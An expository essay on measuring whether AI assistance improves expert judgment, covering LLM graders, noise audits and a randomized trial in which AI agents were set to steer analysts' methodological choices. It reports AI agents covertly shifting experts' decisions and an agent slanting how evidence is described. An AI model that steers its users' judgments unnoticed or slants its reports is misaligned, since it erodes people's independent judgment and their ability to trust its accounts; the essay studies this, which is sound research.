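Sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind contract law students ask, and answered them. They then compared answers by colleagues and by AI systems without knowing which was which. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* reports that the professors preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of 2,918 comparisons, and that the AI did about as well as the best of the professors. The systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

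The paper's title claims that professors prefer the AI's answers. Stanford Law School's title, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, makes a stronger claim, which follows from the first only if professors prefer the better answer.

Some evidence supports that assumption. The professors flagged 3.5 percent of the AI's answers as harmful, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues' answers, and a preference for polished prose would not obviously produce that gap. Length doesn't seem to explain the AI's whole lead either. If the AI's answers were always longer and otherwise no better, a length effect as large as the one in JudgmentBench would lift them to about 63 percent, which would account for roughly half of the lead. But JudgmentBench used different tasks, and a professor busy marking may put less care into a short reply than into advice for a client.

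The number of comparisons also makes the result look more precise than it is, because the same 16 people made all of them. A different group of 16 might write better answers or have different tastes. No professor answered questions with the AI's help, so the study measures how good the AI is as a tutor but not whether its assistance improves expert judgment.

Blinding graders to who wrote each text probably mattered here. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated versions of a legal document labelled as written by a person or an AI system. They generally preferred a wordy version to a brief one, but rated the wordy version labelled as AI-written below the brief version labelled as human-written. They also judged documents labelled as human-written to be more correct. Graders who recognise an AI's style may therefore mark a text down even if nobody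 has told them who wrote it. Researchers can check whether graders recognise AI writing by asking them to guess the author of each text after scoring it. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the grading was not really blind.

### Language models as graders

Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500. An LLM grader can do the same work for far less, so researchers increasingly use one, including to grade judgments from the trial with judges in Pakistan.

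A Polish experiment shows how unreliable an AI grader can be. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment as part of an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three AI systems in the 2025 exam and had the official committee mark their work. They then asked GPT-4o to mark the same judgments, giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each cell of the table shows the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

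| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100, including other criteria) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee would have failed all three judgments for fundamental errors, while GPT-4o's marks would have put them all far above the pass mark of 50. The committee and GPT-4o agreed most on language and least on the law. The committee's feedback mentions citations of provisions that do not exist and a legal problem that GPT-4.1 had invented. The members admitted that they too had found the judgments convincing until they read them closely.

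Generous marks alone would not spoil a trial, because adding 50 points to every judgment would leave the difference between two groups unchanged. The more serious problem is that GPT-4o barely distinguished good work from bad. The committee scored GPT-4.1's judgment 29 points higher than the one by Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, while GPT-4o scored it only 3 points higher. If an assistant had raised a judge's work from Bielik's standard to GPT-4.1's, GPT-4o would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

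This was one exam case with three judgments, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The committee also presumably knew that AI systems had written the work, which could have made it harsher. But anyone can check its complaint about non-existent provisions.

Better instructions do not necessarily bring an AI grader's ratings closer to those of experts. *Savaal* (2025), a study of AI-written questions for testing how well people understand a document, found that GPT-4o's ratings of 420 questions did not match those of human experts. The researchers revised the instructions extensively, partly with software that optimises them automatically, but the correlation with the experts' ratings did not improve.

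Newer models do well on JudgmentBench by the researchers' standard, which is how often they pick the intended answer in pairwise comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 89 percent of the time, GPT-5.4-mini 70 percent and GPT-5.4 60 percent, compared with 67 percent for the lawyers. Claude may be a better judge of legal work than the lawyers, or it may be better at detecting what an earlier Claude model does when told to be excellent, such as writing more. Matching the intended order is also different from agreeing with lawyers. The researchers ranked the three levels on each task, once from GPT-5.4's pairwise choices and once from the lawyers', and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.375.

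With rubrics, GPT-5.4 favoured the intended answer only 43 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. It gave the excellent answers more points for their content than the intermediate ones, 10.3 on average against 9.4, but it also deducted more for faults, 3.0 against 1.9, so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall. Longer answers may give a grader more to fault, in which case length can hurt a text's score as well as help it.

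### When one model family assists and grades

If another copy of the judge's AI assistant grades the ruling, it will probably miss any misreading of the law that the judge took from the assistant, and so count the error as a success.

An LLM grader can also inflate the assisted judge's score when nobody has made an error about the law. Karp and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM graders favoured text written by LLMs. In a trial of AI assistance, mainly one group's work contains such text, so the preference goes straight into the measured effect:

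measured effect = true effect + (grader's average error on assisted work − grader's average error on unassisted work)

If the LLM grader gives assisted memos 0.6 points too many and unassisted memos 0.2 too many, a true gain of 0.3 appears as 0.7. A high correlation between the LLM's scores and an expert's would not reveal this bias, because each error shifts a whole group's scores and barely changes the ranking within the group.

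It is unclear how strongly models favour their own family in legal grading. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o scored Claude's judgment two points higher than GPT-4.1's, so it did not do so there, but one exam is very little evidence. Using a grader from a different company is a sensible but partial precaution, because models from different companies can make similar judgments. On the court cases that had split human judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the courts.

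### What checking against experts can repair

Researchers usually justify an LLM grader by showing that it agrees with experts, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose three lawyers each give the right label to 80 percent of memos, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree on 68 percent of memos. Their majority will be right on 90 percent, so a fourth, equally accurate lawyer will agree with the majority on 74 percent. An LLM that also agreed with the majority on 74 percent would appear to agree with lawyers more than they agree with one another, although it is no more accurate than any of them. Nagl finds that studies of legal graders often make this kind of comparison. A fairer one would leave out each lawyer in turn and test whether the LLM or that lawyer agrees more with the others.

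Expert guidance can greatly improve an LLM grader. The strongest example so far is *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, by a team from two universities and Forum AI, a company that builds such graders. Experts wrote detailed standards for judging the sources in AI-written news answers. A Claude-based grader using these standards identified problematic sources with a kappa of 0.79 against the experts' consensus, compared with 0.03 when Claude wrote its own standards. The improvement was smaller for an answer's overall sourcing, where the correlation with the experts rose from 0.14 to 0.37. Recognising a state-controlled news outlet is also much easier than judging a legal argument.

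Experts can also correct a bias towards assisted work if they grade a random sample from each group. In the example above, they would find errors of 0.6 and 0.2 and subtract the difference of 0.4 from the measured effect, leaving the true gain of 0.3. Their grades have to be independent, because people tend to drift towards a mark they have seen. Researchers also have to repeat the check whenever the model changes. Nagl cites a case in which updates changed a grader's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

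None of this removes the experts' own errors or resolves disputes among them. If the experts reward length, a grader trained to match them will reward it too, and their agreement will look excellent. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles most disagreements between raters, and a larger group votes on the deepest ones. The researchers accept that a different panel might have produced different answers. An LLM grader calibrated this way applies the winning side's view to every case, and its grades don't reflect the other side's view at all.

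LLM graders may take the majority's side even without such training. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners disagreed about how to mark answers the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 LLM graders, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range. None reproduced the dissenting examiner's reading, which was also defensible. Adding more LLM graders to such a panel would increase its agreement without making it fairer to the dissenter.

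A more direct test would use work that deserves high marks on both sides of a dispute. Researchers could ask skilled lawyers to write the best possible orders for each side, one granting five years of emails and the other granting one year. Graders, human or AI, who measure the quality of the reasoning should score both orders highly and give either a lower score if a decisive reason is removed. If a grader's marks depend mostly on which order the judge made, a trial that uses those marks will measure how far AI moves judges towards the grader's view. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternatives to the model solution.

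## Trials that randomise what the AI recommends

Researchers can test whether an AI assistant changes experts' conclusions even when nobody can say which conclusion is right. In the email dispute, they could randomly assign each judge a version of the assistant that argues for five years of emails or one that argues for one year. If the assistant has no influence, about the same share of judges in both groups will order five years.

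A trial like this measures how much the AI's recommendation influences judges, not the assistance effect, so it can't show whether their rulings improved. Both recommendations should be defensible, because if one were plainly wrong, the trial would become a known-answer test of whether judges can spot bad advice.

### How much analysts differ without AI

Data analysts often have to choose between defensible options. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The teams used different statistical models and adjusted for different features of the players and matches.

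*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) notes that the teams' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results, either in that study or in a later one of the same kind. Beliefs seem to matter more on some questions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a case in which researchers' findings aligned with their prior beliefs, so two groups drew different conclusions.

The split between teams shows that competent people make different choices without guidance, which leaves an AI assistant a lot of room to influence those choices. It doesn't prove that every approach was sound, because some of the 29 analyses were probably better than others.

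In an early experiment on steering, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 ordinary people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant shifted both their posts and their answers to a later survey towards that side. Professionals might resist such steering better when making a choice within their own field.

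### Fifty analysts and a farm-advice programme

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* tested this with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate a programme's effect from other differences between participants and non-participants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the trial in October 2026. The specialists worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run the code for an analysis. All of them had passed a test of causal inference. About 65 percent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

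The client was a fictional farming cooperative with a paid advice service, which about 40 percent of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to subsidise the service for everyone or discontinue it. The board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but hadn't defined productivity.

Each analyst had to make four choices about method. A coin toss for each choice decided which option the analyst's agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The researchers told the agents to make an honest case for the assigned option, barred them from misrepresenting the data, and told them to give way if the evidence went against it. OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the share of analysts who chose the agent's option on each decision:

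| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Comparison | Change in enrolled farms relative to other farms, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

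Such choices can change the conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose the advice raises yields by 6 percent on big farms and 1 percent on small ones, and that a fifth of the farms are big but grow 60 percent of the crop. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 percent, below the board's threshold. If farms are weighted by production, it is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 percent, which meets the threshold. Both calculations are valid because they measure different things, the average gain per member and the gain in the cooperative's total harvest.

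Across the four choices, analysts picked the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had no influence, the expected figure would be 50 percent, even if one option were much more popular than the other. For example, if 90 percent of analysts would always pick yield per hectare and the rest would always pick the alternative, analysts would match agents that favour yield per hectare 90 percent of the time and agents that oppose it 10 percent of the time. The coin flip makes both kinds of agent equally common, so the average would be 50 percent.

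To turn the following rate into an effect, call the options A and B and let f be the rate at which analysts follow the agent, averaged over the two directions. Then:

shift in the probability of choosing A = f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

With f = 0.86, analysts choose A 86 percent of the time when the agent favours A and 14 percent of the time when it favours B, a shift of 72 percentage points. By the same formula, the shift was about 84 points for the measure of productivity and 62 for the farms covered.

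The 72 points mean that 72 percent of the choices would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently, as long as nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it. The other 28 percent would have stayed the same, and in half of those the agent happened to favour the option the analyst would have chosen anyway, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86. The 凤凰网 report's headline, that AI controlled 86 percent of top experts' key decisions, overstates the result by counting these coincidences.

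Fifty people are enough to establish an effect this large. Even if each analyst's four choices were only as informative as one, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way on the 86 percent, or about 20 points on the shift.

### Changing a stated view

Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent made its case switched in 60 percent of cases when it argued for the other option and in 6 percent when it agreed with them. The 6 percent is a baseline, since people sometimes change their minds without any prompting. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 points.

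This suggests that stating a view first gives analysts some protection from the agent's influence. If the agent opposed the analysts who did so half the time, they ended up on its side in (94 + 60) / 2 = 77 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for all choices. But analysts chose whether to state a view, and those who did may already have felt more strongly, so asking everyone to commit first might not have the same effect.

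### The final recommendation

The agents had less visible influence on the advice to the board. A fifth coin toss decided whether the agent favoured rolling the programme out or discontinuing it, and analysts could also suggest a one-year trial. According to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, 54 percent of analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favoured it and 36 percent when it did not. The margin of error on that 18-point gap is roughly 27 points either way, because each group had only about 25 analysts.

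The main statistical test also included the option of a one-year trial. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, gives p = 0.037 without adjustments and p = 0.069 in the main model, which adjusts for some of the analysts' characteristics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent's preference made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Both tests were one-sided, so they counted only shifts towards the agent's side. Ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double the values to 0.07 and 0.14, both above 0.05. The main model estimated a shift of 17 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no direct effect to a large one.

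The weaker result makes sense, because by this stage analysts had an estimate and a threshold from the board. Someone who has calculated a gain of 1 percent can't easily recommend a rollout. When the agent favoured a policy, analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend it even though their own estimate did not support it, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110).

However, the agents had already influenced the estimates. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue just from which methods the agent had favoured, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, and the sample is small, so the result needs repeating. Still, it shows how a study that recorded only the last step could miss most of an assistant's influence. For example, a judge might accept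 an AI system's view of which costs count, which could settle the motion, and then reject its suggested ruling on the emails.

### What the analysts noticed

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When asked to justify them, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who gave it most of the credit. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others.

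The answers don't quite establish that the analysts had been influenced without knowing it, although several commentators drew that conclusion. Someone asked to justify a choice will normally give reasons for it, not explain where those reasons came from. Judges often adopt counsel's arguments without thinking they came up with them themselves. Good reasons to measure yield per hectare are also limited in number, so some analysts would have given the same ones unaided, though that makes near-identical wording harder to explain. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

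The ratings are better evidence because, at least as a group, people who called the recommendation their own were wrong about how much the agent had affected it. Experts were misjudging what influenced them long before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment that gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment.

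In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a blog post on the trial, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Trials that randomise the advice avoid this problem because they compare what people did when given different advice. A court that relies on judges to disclose when AI has affected a ruling would not have that comparison.

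### How far the result reaches

The 72 points come from one task in one profession with one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they don't measure the influence of AI on experts in general. The researchers also strengthened the agents' preferences to make the effect measurable, whereas an ordinary assistant may favour an option only mildly, or describe both. The analysts were advising a fictional cooperative, so they had little reason to dispute how the farms were weighted.

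Anthropic was studying its own product, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study. But the company would presumably have preferred a less embarrassing result, and the researchers had registered their four main measures.

The comparison probably left out the people most wary of AI, because 11 of the 61 recruited analysts chose to work without the agent. If the agent would not have swayed those 11 at all, the shift across all 61 would have been 72 × 50 / 61 = 59 points, which is still large.

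Those 11 also provide the trial's only evidence on whether the agent improved the work. Three of the 50 analysts with the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. These differences are big, but the analysts chose whether to use the agent, and Mediafax reports that those who worked alone had less experience on average. The agent may well have prevented errors, but less experienced analysts may also make more of them with or without an agent. Because a coin toss decided what the agents favoured but not who had an agent, the trial gives a good estimate of the agents' influence but a poor estimate of whether having one helped.

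### Is it a mistake to follow the agent?

TecnoAndroid argues that an analyst who follows a convincing, methodologically sound argument has not necessarily given up intellectual autonomy. Both options were defensible, so no choice in the table was an error. An analyst who hears a good reason to weight by production, and has no strong reason not to, can sensibly do so and spend the time on something else. Judges treat a trusted clerk's advice in much the same way. The trial had no group advised by a human colleague, so nobody knows whether 72 points is unusual.

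This defence assumes that the analysts followed the agents because the arguments were good. People also follow AI when the advice is bad. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always reply "I don't know". They chose that reply much less often when they saw a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. The participants were not specialists working in their own field, but the result makes it risky to assume that people who follow AI advice at a high rate have weighed the argument.

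The other worry is that a coin flip determined most of the methods, and through them much of the advice to the board. This would be a concern even if every analyst had thought carefully. Whether big farms should count for more depends partly on whom the cooperative exists to serve, and its members might have strong feelings about that. In ordinary use, the agent's preference may be just as arbitrary as a coin flip, since it may be a by-product of training that neither the analyst nor the board chose.

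Unaided analysts have arbitrary habits too, such as favouring the method their supervisor taught them. Replacing an analyst's habit with a model's equally arbitrary recommendation does no obvious harm in a single analysis. But the habits of 29 teams vary, and readers who see 29 results can tell that the answer depends on the method. If all the teams consult a model that tends to recommend the same method, they may reach a consensus that only appears independent.

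### Whether ordinary assistants lean the same way

How serious this is depends on whether an AI model favours the same option every time. Much of the evidence from tests of AI models as analysts suggests that their choices vary. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeated an earlier many-analysts study by Menkveld and colleagues with AI agents in place of people. The agents did not converge on one best method, and they mostly disagreed about the same choices that divide human researchers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex used as wide a range of methods as human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications. An economics paper by Serafin Grundl, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), found that AI systems and human economists had similar median estimates, but that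 the humans produced more extreme estimates.

The effect on a profession can be worked out roughly by combining a model's consistency with its influence. Let q be the share of sessions in which the model favours option A. If analysts follow it 86 percent of the time in either direction, then:

share of analysts who choose A = 0.86q + 0.14(1 − q) = 0.14 + 0.72q

If a model favours A in half of its sessions, the profession remains evenly divided, but most analysts' choices now depend on which option the model happened to favour in their session. If it favours A in 90 percent of sessions, 79 percent of analysts will choose A.

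A model whose analyses vary on average can also make some choices almost the same way every time. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked an AI agent to estimate effects from survey data. When the agent worked in the programming language R, it reported effects for individuals on every run, and in Python it reported effects for the population. Nesta attributes this to the most popular software library in each language, which is unrelated to the research question. In a second test, Nesta's own analysts had concluded that the data violated the assumptions behind a statistical method, but none of the agent's runs reached that conclusion. The second case is more troubling because an analyst who followed the agent would miss a possible flaw rather than choose between two sound methods.

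Models can also carry expectations about the subject into the analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents the same medical data under different descriptions. When the exposure was described as alcohol, which most people expect to be harmful, the agents always concluded that it was harmful. When the description made harm seem unlikely, they reached that conclusion 88 percentage points less often. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions stated which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also explained that some variables recorded things that happened after the exposure. The farm board did not define productivity, which may have left the agents more room to influence the analysts than a clearer brief would have.

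A model's preference may affect how it describes results without changing the numbers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports that when Claude Code was told to select findings that supported a hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but it described the evidence as supportive almost every time. A minister who read only the summary would get a slanted account, even if a policy analyst had checked the calculations and found nothing wrong.

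### Testing what would help

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose several remedies, according to Mediafax. The agent could argue for both options or ask for the expert's opinion before giving its own. Organisations could also specify which decisions people must make themselves. Turner suggests standing instructions that make the assistant point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Researchers could test most of these with the same coin toss if they gave some analysts the ordinary agent and others the modified one, then compared the shifts.

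A smaller shift would not always be an improvement, because an expert who ignores every argument has a shift of zero. Researchers could separate good judgment from stubbornness by randomising the quality of the argument as well as its direction. In the email dispute, some judges would read a sound argument for ordering one year of emails or five, and others would read an argument for the same order that relied on a cost estimate the invoices contradict. Judges who followed the sound arguments much more often than the flawed ones would be responding to reasons. If they followed both equally often, it would be hard to argue that their agreement with the assistant came from their own judgment, even on a motion where either order was acceptable.

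## Measures built from the judgments alone

Most courts have a great many rulings but no answer key for disputed motions, no panel of blind graders and no way to randomise what an AI system recommends. Some methods estimate quality from the judgments themselves, by measuring how consistent experts are, how they disagree, or whether people who usually disagree accept the same answer. Researchers can apply these methods to questions that nobody will ever settle. But each method assumes something about why experts agree, and giving them all the same AI assistant can make that assumption false.

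### Noise audits

In a noise audit, an organisation has several experts judge the same cases separately and measures how far apart their answers are. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that he became interested in the subject after seeing how much insurance underwriters differed when they judged the same thing. Cox's experiment, in which 61 judges split on the same pretrial disputes, was effectively a noise audit.

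In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare experts to people shooting at a target. Shots that cluster in the wrong place show bias, and scattered shots show noise. A noise audit doesn't need a right answer because the scatter can be measured from the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible.

If there is a right answer, each expert's error is the bias that all the experts share plus that expert's own deviation from the average judgment. The deviations average zero, so squaring the errors and averaging them gives:

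mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose judges assess damages in thousands of dollars, and an AI assistant makes their awards more alike but pulls them all in one direction:

| | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| With AI, smaller bias | 8 | 4 | 80 |
| With AI, larger bias | 12 | 4 | 160 |

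The AI improves the awards in the second row and makes them worse in the third. A noise audit would show noise falling from 10 to 4 in both cases. The AI helps only if its bias is below about 9.2 (the square root of 100 − 16), and the audit cannot measure the bias.

Even the AI in the second row, which improves each judge's award, could roughly double the error on a court where three judges sit together. If the court awards the average of three independent assessments, the noise² is divided by three but the bias stays the same. The error is then 100 / 3 = 33 without AI and 64 + 16 / 3 = 69 with it.

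A noise audit sets a lower limit on error. If judges' awards in the same case have a standard deviation of 10, the mean squared error of those awards is at least 100, whatever the right award is. A fall in noise lowers this limit but doesn't show that error has fallen. The analysts who advised the farming cooperative chose their agent's option 86 percent of the time. If every agent had favoured the same option, two analysts would have agreed on about 76 percent of choices, whichever option it was.

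The formula also assumes that each case has one right answer. If the law really lets a judge order either one year of emails or five, some of the variation between judges is legitimate discretion. Litigants may still want less variation, since few people like the outcome of their case to depend on which judge they get. But that is an argument for equal treatment, and it would apply even if reducing the variation made rulings no more accurate.

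### Consistent about the right things

A judge who awards every plaintiff $50,000 is perfectly consistent and useless. To deal with this, Weiss and Shanteau proposed the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). It rewards experts who respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose a judge assesses damages for a minor injury and a serious one, then assesses the same two files again some months later. In tens of thousands of dollars, the awards are 3 and 5 for the minor injury and 7 and 9 for the serious one. The averages are 4 and 8, and the overall average is 6. Using the standard measures from analysis of variance:

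discrimination = 2 × [(4 − 6)² + (8 − 6)²] / 1 = 16

inconsistency = [(3 − 4)² + (5 − 4)² + (7 − 8)² + (9 − 8)²] / 2 = 2

The index is 16 / 2 = 8. It would also be 8 if the judge had given the larger awards to the plaintiff with the minor injury, or had made all four awards ten times as large.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, accept that a high score does not guarantee correct judgments. They compared the index with accuracy on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The rank correlation between the index and accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. These are moderate correlations from small samples, so the index could easily rank two people in the wrong order.

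Other evidence is mixed. Weiss and colleagues cite a study of simulated air traffic control in which scores rose with training and fell when there were more planes to manage. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no relationship between scores and flight experience when people rated the risk of flying in various weather conditions. Scores did not differ significantly between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students. Weiss and colleagues point out that experience is not the same as expertise, but one would still expect pilots to judge flying weather better than geography students.

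AI assistance makes the index harder to interpret. If an assistant always suggests the same award for the same file, a judge who copies it will have zero inconsistency, and the index will be infinite as long as the suggested awards differ between files. This would happen whether the assistant was excellent or based damages on the plaintiff's postcode.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Who disagrees with whom can be more informative than the total amount of disagreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate experts' error rates when several of them classify the same cases and nobody knows the right answers. A computer does this in a loop:

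1. Take the majority's answer in each case as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each expert's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the experts who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

A simplified version with three judges shows why this can work. Suppose they decide the same yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Let d be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that d is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect judge. For any two judges:

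2 × agreement − 1 = d₁ × d₂

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent, the products d₁d₂, d₁d₃ and d₂d₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64, so d₁ = 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for judge 2 and 70 percent for judge 3.

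On yes-or-no questions, judges with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would agree exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent. To estimate accuracy from agreement, researchers therefore have to assume that experts are usually right. They also have to assume that the judges' errors are independent, which is unlikely if the judges share an AI assistant.

Suppose all three judges are right 80 percent of the time without AI. Judges 1 and 2 then get an assistant that is right only 70 percent of the time. Each of them copies it in a randomly chosen half of their cases and decides independently in the rest, so their accuracy falls to 75 percent. But they now agree with each other on 73 percent of cases and with judge 3 on 65 percent. The calculation gives:

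| Percent correct | Judge 1 (AI) | Judge 2 (AI) | Judge 3 (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 84 | 84 | 72 |

The AI made two judges worse, but the estimates suggest that it made them better and that the unassisted judge is the weakest of the three. If judge 3 started using the assistant in the same way, the estimate for all three would be 84 percent. The effect is similar to scoring judges against an answer key that shares their errors, except that here the assisted judges' own answers serve as the key.

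Researchers could avoid some of this by having judges record a provisional ruling before they see the AI's suggestion. They could then estimate the right answers by applying the method to the provisional rulings, and score the final rulings against those estimates. This would still fail if the judges had all learned the same misconception from an AI system on earlier cases.

### When each expert sees different cases

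Dawid and Skene's method needs several experts to judge the same case, but a court normally assigns each motion to one judge. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) offers a method for experts whose cases do not overlap. It builds on earlier work by Geva and Saar-Tsechansky that ranks experts without any known answers.

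The ranking method trains a separate statistical model on each expert's past decisions. To assess one tax auditor, for example, it uses the other auditors' models to predict what they would have decided in her cases. Her score is the share of her decisions that match the prediction, with more weight on cases where the models' confidence is high.

These scores rank the experts but do not give their accuracy. To convert the scores to accuracies, Dong and colleagues take the few cases with known answers and create artificial experts by reversing a chosen share of the correct answers. An artificial expert with 20 percent of the answers reversed is right 80 percent of the time. They score many such experts to learn which accuracy each score corresponds to, then use this to convert the real experts' scores. The full method combines this estimate with a simple count of each expert's correct answers,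 depending on which seems more reliable.

In a simulation based on tax audits, 20 artificial auditors had accuracies between 61 and 80 percent. With five known answers per auditor, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by 4.1 percentage points on average, compared with 14.2 points for estimates based only on how many of the five each auditor got right. With 100 known answers per auditor, the two approaches were equally accurate.

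The advantage was smaller with real people. Forty crowd workers each classified 200 product reviews as positive or negative. With five known answers per worker, the average error was 6.0 points, compared with 9.6 for counting. A single model trained only on the known answers did almost as well, at 6.2 points. Classifying a review is also much easier than answering most questions that reach a court.

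Dong and colleagues tested one form of dependence between experts by making all of them 20 points less accurate on the same group of cases. The method still did at least as well as the alternatives. But the experts were right on 41 to 60 percent of those cases, so they didn't all favour the same wrong answer. If judges shared an assistant with a consistent bias, the models that imitate them would learn the bias, and a judge who resisted it would get a lower score. A few cases with known answers could reveal the problem, but only if they included the kinds the assistant gets wrong.

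The models also can use only the information in the records. If a judge limits an email search because of something a witness said at the hearing, and the database lists only the type of claim and the amount at stake, a well-founded ruling may look like an error.

### Rewarding informative answers

Experts may also give a convenient answer instead of their real opinion, especially when no outcome will prove them wrong. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed a way to reward honesty on such questions. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

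information score = ln (actual share / average predicted share)

The average is geometric. Suppose a court asks its judges whether the email order should cover one year or five. Forty percent choose one year, but the average prediction was 25 percent, so that answer scores ln (0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. Sixty percent choose five years, but the average prediction was 75 percent, so that answer scores ln (0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. A separate score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

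A judge who sincerely prefers one year can reasonably treat her own opinion as evidence that others share it. She will therefore expect that opinion to be more common than her colleagues predict, so she expects her honest answer to score best. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy under certain conditions, including that the group is large, its members start from the same assumptions, and each believes everyone else is honest.

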